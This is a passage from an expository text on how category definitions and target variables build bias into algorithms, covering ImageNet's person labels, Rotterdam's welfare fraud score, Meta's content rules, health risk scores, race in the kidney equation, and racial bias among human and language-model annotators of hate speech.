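Yang and colleagues, who include some of ImageNet's creators, had twelve graduate students review the dataset's person categories and flag as "unsafe" any labels that were offensive or might offend if misapplied, such as those for religion or sexual orientation. Crowd workers then rated how easily they could picture each remaining category, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy), and the team recommended keeping those that averaged at least 4.

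| Step | Categories removed | Categories left | Images left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original person categories | – | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Remove "unsafe" labels | 1,593 | 1,239 | 577,244 |
| Remove labels that are hard to picture | 1,081 | 158 | 133,697 |

The first step relied on twelve people's judgment of which labels might offend. They flagged "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist" but passed "vegetarian", which the second step removed. Yang and colleagues warn that "safe" means only that a label isn't offensive in itself, and that inferring the label from a photograph may still be impossible, useless or unethical.

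In the second step, the team wanted to know whether a photograph can show that someone belongs to a category. As a proxy, workers rated how easily the word brought an image to mind. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5 and "sister" 4.6, although a photograph of a daughter shows only a girl or a woman. The team noticed the mismatch but kept the measure because psychologists already had well-tested procedures for it.

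They also trained a classifier on 143 of the "safe" categories. It was right 63.8% of the time for categories that people found easy to picture and 53% of the time for the rest, so accuracy was fairly weakly related to ease of picturing. It recognised "ancient" (a person who lived in ancient times) 89% of the time, because many of the pictures were of old artefacts. It recognised "bridegroom", which scored 5 for ease of picturing, only 40% of the time, mainly because ImageNet had a second bridegroom category with a slightly different definition. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a category describes anything visible about a person.

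ImageNet (2021) announced that it had removed 2,702 categories from the full download, slightly more than the 2,674 in the team's paper. Few developers seem to have switched to the new version. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, checked 65 models in a large public library of pretrained vision models and found that one used the new version, although 20 of the models came after the removal. Another 24 used the old version, and 38 used Google's or Microsoft's own copies.

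The clean-up was also incomplete. More than 25,000 images from the old version remained under a different label, and some pictures once labelled "lover" were now labelled "bosom". Luccioni and Crawford could not find out how many commercial systems had used the old categories. Developers often adapt trained models to other tasks, so a model trained on a picture labelled "failure" may never apply that word to anyone.

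### Is a better list enough?

Crawford and Paglen argue that deleting offensive words cannot fix such a collection, because no neutral standpoint exists from which to label people. Brown (2025), in *Ethics and AI Classification*, replies that Crawford leaves it unclear whether anything could fix it. He examines her book *Atlas of AI* (2021), which returns to ImageNet, and finds five arguments. Three allow for a remedy: designers could choose better categories, society could end the injustices that the categories reflect, or designers could stop treating people like objects. The other two allow for none, because one holds that classification always exercises power and the other that classifying by computer always imposes a technical view of the world. Brown thinks she defends the argument about power most strongly.

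His distinction matters because the arguments need different responses. If naming anything distorts it, as Crawford sometimes suggests, the objection applies to "trumpeter" as much as to "failure" and can't explain why one is worse. Yang and colleagues offer a more practical test in a post about their review. They say the ethics of classifying people must be considered separately for each use, and give recognising swimmers for safety monitoring as a use that might be justified.

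Crawford is right, however, that the clean-up addressed a narrower problem than the one she raised. It kept "professor" and "assistant professor", as well as "friend" and "stranger", which depend on a relationship that no photograph of one person can show. None of these words is offensive, and people find them easy to picture, so neither step could remove them.

Brown also credits public criticism, including ImageNet Roulette, with prompting the revision. Yang and colleagues write that they started the review themselves in September 2018, and they had disabled most downloads by January 2019, eight months before *Excavating AI* appeared. The essay therefore can't have prompted the review, though outside attention may have affected how it continued.

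### Rotterdam's welfare fraud score

ImageNet's person categories had no direct consequence for the people in the pictures, but officials in the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a list of categories to decide which welfare recipients to investigate. The consulting firm Accenture built a model that gave each recipient a risk score between 0 and 1, and from about 2018 to 2021 the city selected roughly the top 10% for investigation. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) analysed the model's 315 input variables, which an alderman had published in a letter in August 2021.

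Some of the variables were facts, such as age or number of children, and others were caseworkers' opinions about a person's perseverance or ability to handle setbacks. Van Schie and colleagues picked out fourteen that concern family, sex, language or health, and nine of them appear below. "Importance" is relative to age, the variable that mattered most.

| Variable | Importance | Removed in 2021? |
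|---|---|---|
| Age | 100 | No |
| Days since the city imposed a language requirement | 15.15 | Yes |
| Days excused from job-seeking for medical reasons | 13.82 | Yes |
| Length of current relationship | 12.44 | No |
| Age at first childbirth | 11.17 | No |
| Number of children | 10.85 | No |
| Being a woman | 9.90 | Yes |
| Spoken Dutch | 3.84 | Yes |
| Number of past unmarried partners | 0.45 | No |

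The city removed the variable "being a woman" but kept "age at first childbirth", which it calculated by subtracting the oldest child's age from the mother's. Only mothers have a value for the second variable, so the model could still use it to distinguish many women from men. Anyone who reads the definitions can see this without running the model.

Van Schie and colleagues use the history of Dutch welfare to work out what counts as normal in the list. Benefits long favoured families with a male breadwinner. In the 1970s, publicly funded research linked Surinamese and Antillean families with single motherhood and reliance on welfare. From the 1980s, governments increasingly tied support to a person's efforts to find work and treated those who fell short as possible cheats. Van Schie and colleagues conclude that the model continued an old suspicion of migrant mothers.

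The history makes that reading plausible, but it doesn't establish why these variables were in the model. The paper cites no memo or interview showing that anyone at Accenture or the city chose a variable because of such ideas. The developers may have used whatever caseworkers had recorded. Even then, the old suspicion could have influenced the model through its training cases, which were frauds that staff had already found.

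The omissions are stronger evidence. Van Schie and colleagues found no variable for how much benefit a person had received, how long they had received it, or whether they met the legal conditions for it. Apart from missed appointments, the list contained very little about conduct. Several variables recorded good reasons for not working, such as illness or caring for a relative. Such a list details a person's circumstances but includes little that an investigator could call a sign of deceit.

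Journalists at Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and ran it on anonymised data about residents, varying the characteristics to see how the score changed. Van Schie and colleagues report that a non-Dutch mother with money troubles was among the profiles with the highest risk scores, and that her score rose further if she was young and spoke little Dutch. The journalists also used the city's own audit documents, which suggested that the model was little better at finding fraud than picking people at random.

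### Could a reader have found the bias in advance?

Van Schie and colleagues claim that officials could have identified these biases before using the model, by reading its categories in light of the history of Dutch welfare. Their study cannot prove this, because they worked from a letter written about three years after the city began using the score and already knew what the journalists had found. The importance figures also did not exist until Accenture had trained the model.

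The figures also don't show whether a higher value raised or lowered the score. An importance of 10.85 for "number of children" means only that the model relied on it to some extent. The journalists' tests showed whether the model treated mothers as more or less suspicious than other people, which a reader could not tell from the list alone.

A more modest version of the claim is defensible. An official who read the 315 variables in 2017 could have asked why a fraud model used information about a person's past partners but not the amount of benefit that person received. Dutch police had done something similar with a system that predicts where crimes will happen. They used the percentage of residents with a "non-Western" migration background during testing but dropped it before the national launch in 2017. The system still learned from past crime reports, which reflect earlier decisions about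 where to look for crime.

A system can also be biased even if its category list looks acceptable. Amsterdam left sex and nationality out of a similar welfare model and still found bias in a pilot. To test the method properly, researchers could give analysts the category lists from many systems without showing them the results, then compare the analysts' predictions with later audits. Van Schie and colleagues list eight Dutch systems, all chosen because they were known to discriminate, so these cases can't show how often an analyst would raise a false alarm.

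### Meta's exception for claims of mental illness

Content rules are category lists too, and companies use them to instruct human reviewers and to train classifiers. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had a rule against insulting people as mentally ill because of a protected characteristic such as race, religion or sexual orientation. On 7 January 2025 it added an exception to its hateful conduct policy, allowing "allegations of mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation".

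The rule itself gave two reasons: political and religious debate about "transgenderism and homosexuality", and the joking use of words like "weird". Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, added that people should be free to say on its platforms what they can say on television or in Congress. He also said Meta had been removing too many harmless posts by mistake.

The idea that gay people are mentally ill can be traced to a diagnosis that American psychiatrists voted to drop in 1973. The exception was worded neutrally, so a user could also call heterosexual people ill, but its stated reason mentioned only homosexuality and transgender people. People argue about religion at least as much as about sexuality, yet the exception did not let users call a religion's followers mentally ill. Doctors still diagnose distress about gender, so a defender could argue that people need medical words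 to debate it, but that argument doesn't cover homosexuality.

In April 2025 the Oversight Board, a panel that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, recommended removing the word "transgenderism" from the policy. The board objected to the framing of the category, and its recommendation would have left the exception in place.

The text of a rule is good evidence of what a company permits but poor evidence of what users see. Kaplan also announced that Meta's automated systems would focus on the most serious violations and that the company would wait for a user report before acting on others. Some posts that still broke the rules would therefore stay up, and estimating how many would require a sample of posts.

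### How a "good lead" became a credit score

A published list seldom includes the definitions that its writers considered and rejected, so researchers have to ask the writers or watch them work. In the car-loan study, Passi and Barocas describe a company where one of them worked as a data scientist. Its subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted to buy a car. A manager wanted to improve the quality of these "leads".

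The business team first defined a good lead as someone a dealer would finance. Dealers had different rules, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to lend to them. But few dealers shared their decisions with CarCorp, so the team turned to credit scores, which it had for about a tenth of its leads and only as ranges. Market analysis and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances, so the team made that the new definition of a good lead.

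Many people fell between 476 and 525, on either side of the line, and the best models did slightly better than a coin toss at separating them. The company considered buying more data, but the data scientist could not tell without buying it whether it would help. The project stopped two months later.

Each definition would have treated borrowers differently. Matching would have given most people a chance with some dealer, but it would have repeated whatever prejudices the dealers already had. The credit-score rule might have introduced dealers to people they would normally ignore, but anyone below 500 might never have reached a dealer, even though some dealers may have lent to such people before. Passi and Barocas don't say which is fairer. The team chose largely on the basis of the data available. An analyst who had only the final list would have found two classes, above and below 500, and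 no sign that the team had considered matching.

### Making do with the data at hand

Guerdan and colleagues looked for such choices across many projects. They asked their fifteen data scientists to describe past work, then gave them an imaginary task, such as predicting which students were "academically at-risk". Each participant chose among several possible targets. The researchers then showed them how accurately a model could predict each target and asked them to choose again. This let the researchers observe how participants reasoned about a target, in addition to hearing their recollections of past projects.

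The interviewees mostly started with data collected for another purpose and adjusted the target until it was good enough. The researchers call this "bricolage", the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making something from whatever materials are to hand. Textbooks on measurement advise defining a construct first and then collecting data. Two of the interviewees' strategies appeared earlier: swapping one target for another, as with the complications of diabetes, and refining a definition, as with the diseases of dogs. The other three were borrowing a target or measure from earlier work, combining several outcomes, and using a cheap measure in place of an expensive one.

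One participant combined outcomes to measure the "academic work ethic" of new university students. He or she used test scores to predict each student's school grades, and treated the difference as effort:

work ethic = actual grades − grades predicted from test scores

A student with a predicted average of 3.6 and an actual average of 3.1 would score −0.5, which the data scientist interpreted as a poor work ethic. A student who was ill, or who worked nights to support a family, could have the same score, because the formula measures only the gap between the two averages. Some evidence supported the data scientist's interpretation, since students with low scores were more willing to copy homework and the scores closely matched who stayed at university and graduated. But illness and poverty also make students drop out, so the second finding is weak evidence that the score measured effort.

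One participant's team was building a program to grade essays from one to six. They borrowed the measure of accuracy most common in earlier research, but the model that did best on it almost never gave a six. Some pupils rewrote an essay 30 or more times trying to get a perfect score. The team changed the measure. Nobody would have discovered the problem from the list of grades, which still ran from one to six.

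Another participant wanted to know whether changes to an online mathematics course had helped weak readers, but had reading-test results from only a few schools. The team used pupils' behaviour in an early lesson to estimate their reading ability, and checked the estimates against the test results it had. The participant accepted an imperfect measure because the stakes were low, and thought more tests would take too much of pupils' time. The compromise seems sensible here, but another team may reuse the measure for a decision where the stakes are higher.

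Guerdan and colleagues suggest that participants were less willing to compromise on accuracy than on validity because accuracy can be expressed as a single number. They warn that a team may lower its standards a little with each revision. Some researchers want data scientists to commit to a target before training any model, but Guerdan and colleagues think this would prevent useful adjustments. They suggest that teams instead start by setting a minimum standard for each criterion, including validity, and abandon the project if no target meets them all. If teams published those standards, outsiders could also check whether the final target met them.

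The study includes only the data scientists' side. The researchers did not interview the clinicians and teachers who helped write some of the definitions, or the patients and pupils whom the models classified. Data scientists in finance or social media may face different pressures.

One participant, a data scientist, did abandon a project to build a model that would find patients at risk of coeliac disease among everyone who visited a general clinic. The model predicted test results well, but the data scientist realised that doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill, so it had learned nothing about the others. An analyst reading the category list would have had no reason to question "coeliac disease", which is an ordinary medical category.

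## Patient records scored again: what health algorithms count as need

Like "coeliac disease", "high need" is a category whose name can hide a flaw in the data behind it. Hospitals use it to choose patients for extra care, and researchers who have the patients' records can test it. They keep the same patients and data, train a model on a different target variable, and see who moves up or down the ranking. Suppose a hospital has one place for extra care and two candidates. The first will cost $9,000 next year and has three chronic illnesses, and the second will cost $7,000 and has five. Changing the model's target from cost to the number of chronic illnesses would give the place to the second patient instead of the first.

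When the same patient records are scored again with a different target, meaning the outcome the algorithm predicts, any change in the ranking must come from the target. Experiments on language models that give triage advice can instead change the patient's race in the request. Rescoring also shows how many people a definition of need affects. But it requires data that companies rarely release, and it doesn't show whether the patients who move up the ranking would benefit.

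### A risk score that predicted cost

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied commercial software that US health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes. These programmes give people with complicated illnesses extra appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. By industry estimates, health organisations applied such tools to about 200 million people a year.

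The researchers had records from a large academic hospital for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and asked patients' doctors to consider enrolment if the score was above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings, which depend less on how a doctor describes a patient, also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

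The software predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year without using race, and did so about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who tested only the software's cost predictions would have found almost nothing wrong.

The gap in health arose because caring for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than caring for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues cite earlier research on possible reasons, including difficulties with transport and child care, distrust of doctors, and doctors' prejudices, but they did not measure how much each contributed.

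To estimate how many patients this affected, the researchers simulated a ranking without the gap. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### Three targets for the same patients

The simulation relied on illnesses already in the records, whereas a working model has to predict them. The researchers therefore trained three new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in their target variable. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

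| Target variable | Their share of all costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The best and worst models differ by at most 4.4 percentage points on costs and illness, so a hospital comparing their performance might have considered them interchangeable. But the Black share of the top group is almost twice as high under the illness target as under the cost target. Even under the illness target, that share is far below 46.5%, probably because the model had to predict illness and nobody adjusted its ranking to make the groups equal.

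Doctors made the final enrollment decision for most patients, but they corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, they would have made up 18.3%, and a difference that small could easily be chance. If it had picked the patients with the most predicted illness at each score, the share would have been 26.9%.

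The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients from its own national data. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The company and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to include an improved target in a future version, but the paper came out before any release.

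Predicting future medical expenses is still a common way to choose patients for these programmes, according to *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024).

### Patients' pain instead of radiologists' grades

The target can also be wrong when an expert supplies it. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays, using a scale that researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more pain than white patients with the same grade, and earlier studies suggested that the extra pain had causes outside the knee, such as stress.

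*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, a philosophical commentary, singles out a study by Pierson and colleagues because they built a model to remedy a health disparity, while others had used such models only to detect one. They trained it on 25,049 knee X-rays to predict the pain the patient reported in the X-rayed knee, rather than the radiologist's grade.

The team tested the model on 1,295 other patients. Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than non-Black patients'. Among patients with the same radiologist's grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for only 9% of the original gap. Among patients with the same score from the model, the gap was 6.1 points, so the model accounted for 43%.

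The model's only input was the X-ray, so the image must contain signs of pain that the grade leaves out. The model also predicted pain better than the grade did among patients of the same race, which is evidence that it was not simply recognising race from the X-ray and predicting more pain for Black patients. A model that the team trained without any Black patients explained much less of the gap, so diverse training data mattered too.

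Surgeons are more likely to replace a knee with a worse grade, so the choice of target could affect treatment. The team simulated a rule that offered surgery to patients with severe pain and severe arthritis. When they used the model's score to define severe arthritis, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%. They kept the total number of "severe" knees the same, so other knees must have lost that label.

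The study doesn't show that those patients would do better after surgery, and the team could not tell which features of the X-ray the model used. The model explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. A surgeon who thinks "severe" should mean damage to the joint could object to the target, because it makes the patient's report the standard.

### Race in the kidney equation

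Doctors judge kidney function by the rate at which the kidneys filter blood. The rate is hard to measure directly, so laboratories estimate it from a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The result is the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, and a lower number means worse function. Older equations also included race. According to ConsultantLive, a medical news site, they gave Black patients a result about 16% to 18% higher than other patients of the same age, sex and creatinine level.

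These equations used race as an input, not as the target, and much of the resulting harm came through a threshold. Patients who are not yet on dialysis start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their eGFR falls to 20. If the race adjustment added 16%, a Black patient with an unadjusted result of 20 would get 23.2, and would not qualify until the unadjusted result fell to about 17.2. For a patient losing two points a year, the delay would be nearly a year and a half.

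In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended that every US laboratory switch to an equation that does not use race. The AMA's *Replacing the faulty formula that led to inequity in kidney care* reports that the Veterans Affairs health system told its laboratories to switch by April 2022 and that most said they had done so. On 27 July 2022 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for the national waiting list, barred transplant programmes from using the older equations, according to an OPTN briefing paper (2025).

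The ban on race-adjusted equations did not restore the waiting time that patients had already lost. From 5 January 2023, transplant programmes had to look for Black patients whom the older equations had delayed and backdate their waiting time, according to the national transplant registry (SRTR, 2024). Under OPTN's policy, the transplant system must list the patient as Black or African American, and old records must show an eGFR that was above 20 but would have been 20 or less without the race adjustment. Although OPTN had removed race from the equation, it kept race as a condition for backdating because the adjustment had delayed only patients whom doctors recorded as Black.

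### How much waiting time patients got back

A March 2026 study in JAMA Internal Medicine covered 181,314 transplant candidates, 31.1% of them Black. According to HealthDay (2026), 21,119 candidates had gained waiting time by June 2025. The median gain was 1.7 years, but the total was 51,061 years, an average of about 2.4 each, so some must have gained much more. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts the average wait for a kidney at three to five years.

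When the policy began, transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, while other candidates saw no significant change. Both groups' rates then fell by 0.1 per 1,000 listings a month. The researchers did not assign the policy at random, so something else that happened in early 2023 could have contributed to the rise. But it would have had to help Black candidates and hardly anyone else, so the policy is the most likely explanation.

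*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 Black patients who were eligible for a correction at one transplant centre, and many of them gained nothing.

| What happened | Patients |
|---|---|
| Gained waiting time | 109 |
| Lacked the old laboratory records | 104 |
| Had already received a transplant | 26 |
| Had come off the list | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

Those who gained no time were more likely to have only recent blood tests from dialysis. Someone who first saw a kidney specialist when already close to dialysis may have no earlier results, so the requirement for records probably excluded some of the people with the poorest access to care. These findings come from one centre, but national figures also suggest that the correction reached a minority. CU Anschutz reports that 32% of Black candidates' listings received a correction in the first year, although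 not every Black candidate had lost time.

The correction applies only to people who reached the waiting list. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* notes that patients face other barriers to early kidney care and transplant assessment. In August 2026, 27,487 Black patients were waiting for a kidney (Brevard, 2026, *Kidney disease disproportionately affects Black Americans. Organ donation can help change that*).

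### Does leaving race out improve care?

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from tools that use race. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations called for eGFR calculated without race to be used in medication decisions as well.

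In *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, the economist Charles Manski (2021) argues that the general movement toward race-free risk assessment is a mistake that would harm patients of all races. He reasons that a doctor who knows more about a patient can predict risk more accurately, and can never do worse by using that knowledge well.

Suppose a treatment is worthwhile for anyone whose risk of a disease is above 10%. Two racial groups of equal size have the same test results, but the risk is 14% in one and 4% in the other. A doctor who ignores race estimates everyone's risk at 9% and treats nobody, so the higher-risk group goes without a treatment it needs. If the risks were 16% and 8%, the doctor would estimate 12% and treat everyone, including the lower-risk group, for whom the treatment does more harm than good.

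Critics such as Vyas and colleagues, whom Manski quotes, want a plausible causal reason before anyone adjusts for race. Manski replies that prediction doesn't need one. Doctors ask about breast cancer in a patient's mother and sisters without knowing how much of the family risk comes from genes and how much from a shared environment. He also doesn't think it matters whether race is biological or social, as long as it helps predict illness.

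In his proof, Manski assumes that one patient's care doesn't affect another's. That is often true of a cholesterol drug, but a kidney that goes to one patient can't go to another, and care management programmes have limited places. He also assumes that doctors use accurate predictions of the right outcome. A better prediction of cost would not have helped the Black patients in Obermeyer and colleagues' study. Manski accepts that the choice of target matters, and quotes guidance in which Obermeyer and others tell developers to "focus on the target variable", because a biased target produces biased results whatever the inputs.

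Coots and colleagues measured how much an accurate adjustment for race might help. They trained two simple models of diabetes risk on survey data from about 18,000 people, one with race and one without. The model without race was clearly less accurate, underestimating the risk for Asian people and overestimating it for White people. Yet both models gave 94% of people the same screening advice, and most of the others had a risk so close to the threshold that screening made little difference to them. Using race improved a simplified measure of overall net benefit by 0.2%. Manski may therefore be right about the direction of the effect, but the loss from leaving out race is small in this example, and a health service could reasonably accept it to avoid stigmatising patients.

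The effect can be larger elsewhere, as in kidney testing. Before the new equation for estimating kidney function, many hospitals gave Black patients the result that the old equation produced for non-Black patients. Coots and colleagues point out that this made Black patients' kidneys look worse than they were, because the developers had included race to make the estimates accurate on average for both groups. The error could have led to wrong diagnoses and unnecessary treatment. A later version replaces race with a measurement of cystatin C, a substance in the blood, and is about equally accurate for both groups. If policymakers want Black patients to get more transplants, Coots and colleagues would prefer that they change the rules for allocating kidneys rather than use an inaccurate estimate.

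A rule that never mentions race can also work badly for one racial group. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (2025) cites US research on breast cancer screening, which starts at age 40 in many places. To detect the disease at similar rates in both groups, doctors would have to start screening Black patients ten years earlier than White patients.

### What happens when every group gets the same rate

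Coots and colleagues show that equal detection rates can harm the people they are meant to help. Their example is screening for lung cancer. A scan can find cancer early, but it can also lead to a painful biopsy for someone who is healthy. Experts recommend a scan for people whose estimated risk is above 2%, the point where the expected benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

| Group | Share above the 2% threshold | Threshold that would screen 62% of the group | Cancers missed at 2% | Threshold that would miss about 15% |
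|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 62% | 2.0% | 13% | 2.1% |
| Black | 74% | 2.6% | 10% | 2.3% |
| Hispanic | 36% | 1.2% | 44% | 1.1% |
| Asian | 35% | 1.2% | 28% | 1.3% |

If doctors screened 62% of every group, a Black patient with a 2.4% risk would not get a scan that is probably worthwhile, and an Asian patient with a 1.3% risk would get one that probably isn't. Setting thresholds to miss the same share of cancers in each group causes the same kind of harm. The rates of screening and missed cancers differ mainly because risk differs between the groups, and changing the thresholds doesn't change those risks.

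The argument works only if the risk estimates are right and 2% is the point where benefits outweigh drawbacks for people in every group. If a model underestimates one group's risk, a gap in missed cancers may be the first sign. Investigators still have reason to compare error rates, even if doctors shouldn't set their thresholds to equalise them.

### Outcomes that depend on follow-up

Few clinical tools use race as an input, though most of the public argument has been about it. In *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development* (npj Digital Medicine, December 2025), Obra, Singh and colleagues reviewed 690 tools from MDCalc, a website where doctors look up scores and calculators, and found that only 13 (1.9%) used race or ethnicity.

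By contrast, the outcome in 177 tools (26%) depended on what happened to patients after their first visit. For 70 of these, researchers had to contact at least some patients by telephone or see them again in person. People without a telephone, transport or time off work are harder to reach. Researchers developing a Canadian rule for deciding who needs a head scan, for example, left out patients they could not contact. A tool may then fit the remaining patients well but provide little information about the others, like the coeliac model.

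Obra and colleagues call this "potential" bias because they did not test whether any tool worked worse for a particular group. They also counted tools rather than patients, so an obscure score counted as much as the kidney equation, which laboratories across the United States used. Even so, a hospital that checks its tools only for race will miss a more common problem.

### Choosing the replacement

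Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that biases in the target are fixable. That is true when an organisation has stated its goal and the target doesn't match it. The software's stated purpose was to find people with complex health needs, so illness is clearly a better target than cost for that purpose.

Deciding what should count as need is harder. A count of chronic conditions treats mild high blood pressure and heart failure as equal. It also includes only what doctors have diagnosed, so it can miss illness in the same people a cost target misses. In an example from Coots and colleagues, a model trained on past diabetes diagnoses may underestimate the disease in groups with less access to care. Training the model on blood test results instead avoids much of that problem.

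The sickest patients are not always the ones a programme can help most. Obermeyer and colleagues note that hospitals assume they are, because predicting who will benefit is much harder than predicting who will be ill. One model for lung cancer screening does target benefit, by predicting the years of life that a scan is likely to save. But Black Americans have a shorter life expectancy on average, partly because of differences in income and in where they live, so the model may give them lower priority.

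Avoidable cost is a sensible target for a programme meant to prevent emergencies, and a count of illnesses suits one meant to support the sickest people. In Obermeyer and colleagues' data, targeting avoidable cost would give Black patients 21.0% of the highest-priority places, while targeting the count of illnesses would give them 26.7%. The hospital has to decide what its programme is for, which it cannot learn from patient records.

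## Controlled experiments: changing the annotator or the group named

Patient records can show that two groups received different labels, but the people in those groups also differ in many other ways. In an experiment, researchers change one thing and keep everything else the same. Some have changed what annotators know about the writer of a post. Others have changed a few words of the case, such as the group a sentence insults or a patient's stated income. If the labels then change more often than chance would explain, the researchers know what caused it.

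### Telling annotators about a writer's dialect

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two widely used collections of tweets that paid annotators had labelled for abuse. They used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate whether it was in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, and trained a classifier on each collection.

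Among tweets that annotators had considered inoffensive, one classifier, trained on about 25,000 tweets, flagged 46.3% of those in the dialect as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English more typical of white users. Yet its overall accuracy was higher for the dialect (94.3%, against 87.5%), probably because annotators had called most of the dialect tweets offensive and the classifier labeled them the same way.

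These figures could reflect unusually rude tweets rather than annotators misreading the dialect, because the collection started from a list of hate speech terms. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets and three groups of workers. One group saw only the text, another also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and the third was told to consider the writer's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

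| Information about the tweet | "Could offend someone" | "Offends me" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Writer's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All three groups of workers saw the same tweets, so if the groups were otherwise alike, the instructions account for the drop. Only the small fall from 26.9% to 23.2% could easily be due to chance. The experiment can't show which answers were right. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some may have held back to avoid seeming prejudiced.

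The wording of the question had an even larger effect than the information. Among workers who saw only the text, the share of "yes" answers was 15.6 points higher when they were asked whether it could offend anyone than when they were asked whether it offended them. A definition of "offensive" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whose offence counts.

The problem extended beyond these two collections. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets, and all five tended to predict abuse much more often in African American English. Perspective, a commercial tool from Google's parent company Alphabet, had a similar problem. It gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95%, although speakers of the dialect understand it as a harmless way to say "I saw him yesterday",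 which scored below 10%.

### What annotators believe

Annotators' ratings also vary with their own beliefs. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 people in the United States rated the same 15 posts and answered questions about their beliefs. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, so differences in the score account for about a third of the variation in those ratings. Annotators with higher scores were also more likely to rate African American English as toxic, as were more conservative annotators.

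An annotator's race mattered less than these beliefs. On average, Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white annotators rated them 3.59. The two groups did not differ significantly on whether the posts were racist. A company that recruits a racially mixed group of annotators may therefore still get a narrow range of opinions.

Researchers can't assign people their beliefs, so this part is a survey, not an experiment. A related factor, such as where a person grew up, could explain some of the association. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts under conditions closer to ordinary annotation work. It found the same pattern for anti-Black posts, though with less statistical certainty. Perspective's scores for those posts also matched the ratings of annotators with high racist-belief scores more closely than other annotators' ratings.

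### When a language model is the annotator

Language models used as annotators also penalise African American English. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China. All 19 rated texts in the dialect as less professional in tone and less likely to come from an educated speaker, and rated the writers as less employable. Eighteen also rated the texts as more toxic, but that gap was much smaller. The bias may therefore be a more serious problem in hiring than in moderation.

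Researchers have also run a version of the 2019 experiment in which they tell a model who is speaking. In *Who Speaks Matters* (2024), four language models judged whether texts were hateful, with and without signs of the speaker's ethnicity. Some labels changed, and the number depended on the kind of sign, the ethnicity and the size of the model. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) instead gave the annotator an identity by instructing four models to answer as people with one of 16 personality types. Both the personality and the choice of model affected the labels. On one collection of tweets, almost all the models disagreed with the human labels more than 70% of the time under most personalities.

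Even when a model is not assigned an identity, its labels match some people's more closely than others'. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared small models from Meta and Alibaba with human annotators from several regions. In most comparisons, the models' labels agreed least with those of men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and most with those of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. This ranking may not hold everywhere, because it varied between models when the researchers looked within a single dataset.

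Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, propose combining model labels with a small number of human ones. Their method collects more human labels from the groups whose opinions the model predicts worst, and it estimates how each group would answer instead of looking for one correct label. This suits a researcher who wants to know how many people find a remark rude, but a moderator deciding whether to remove the remark must still choose whose answer to follow.

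### The same sentence about seven groups

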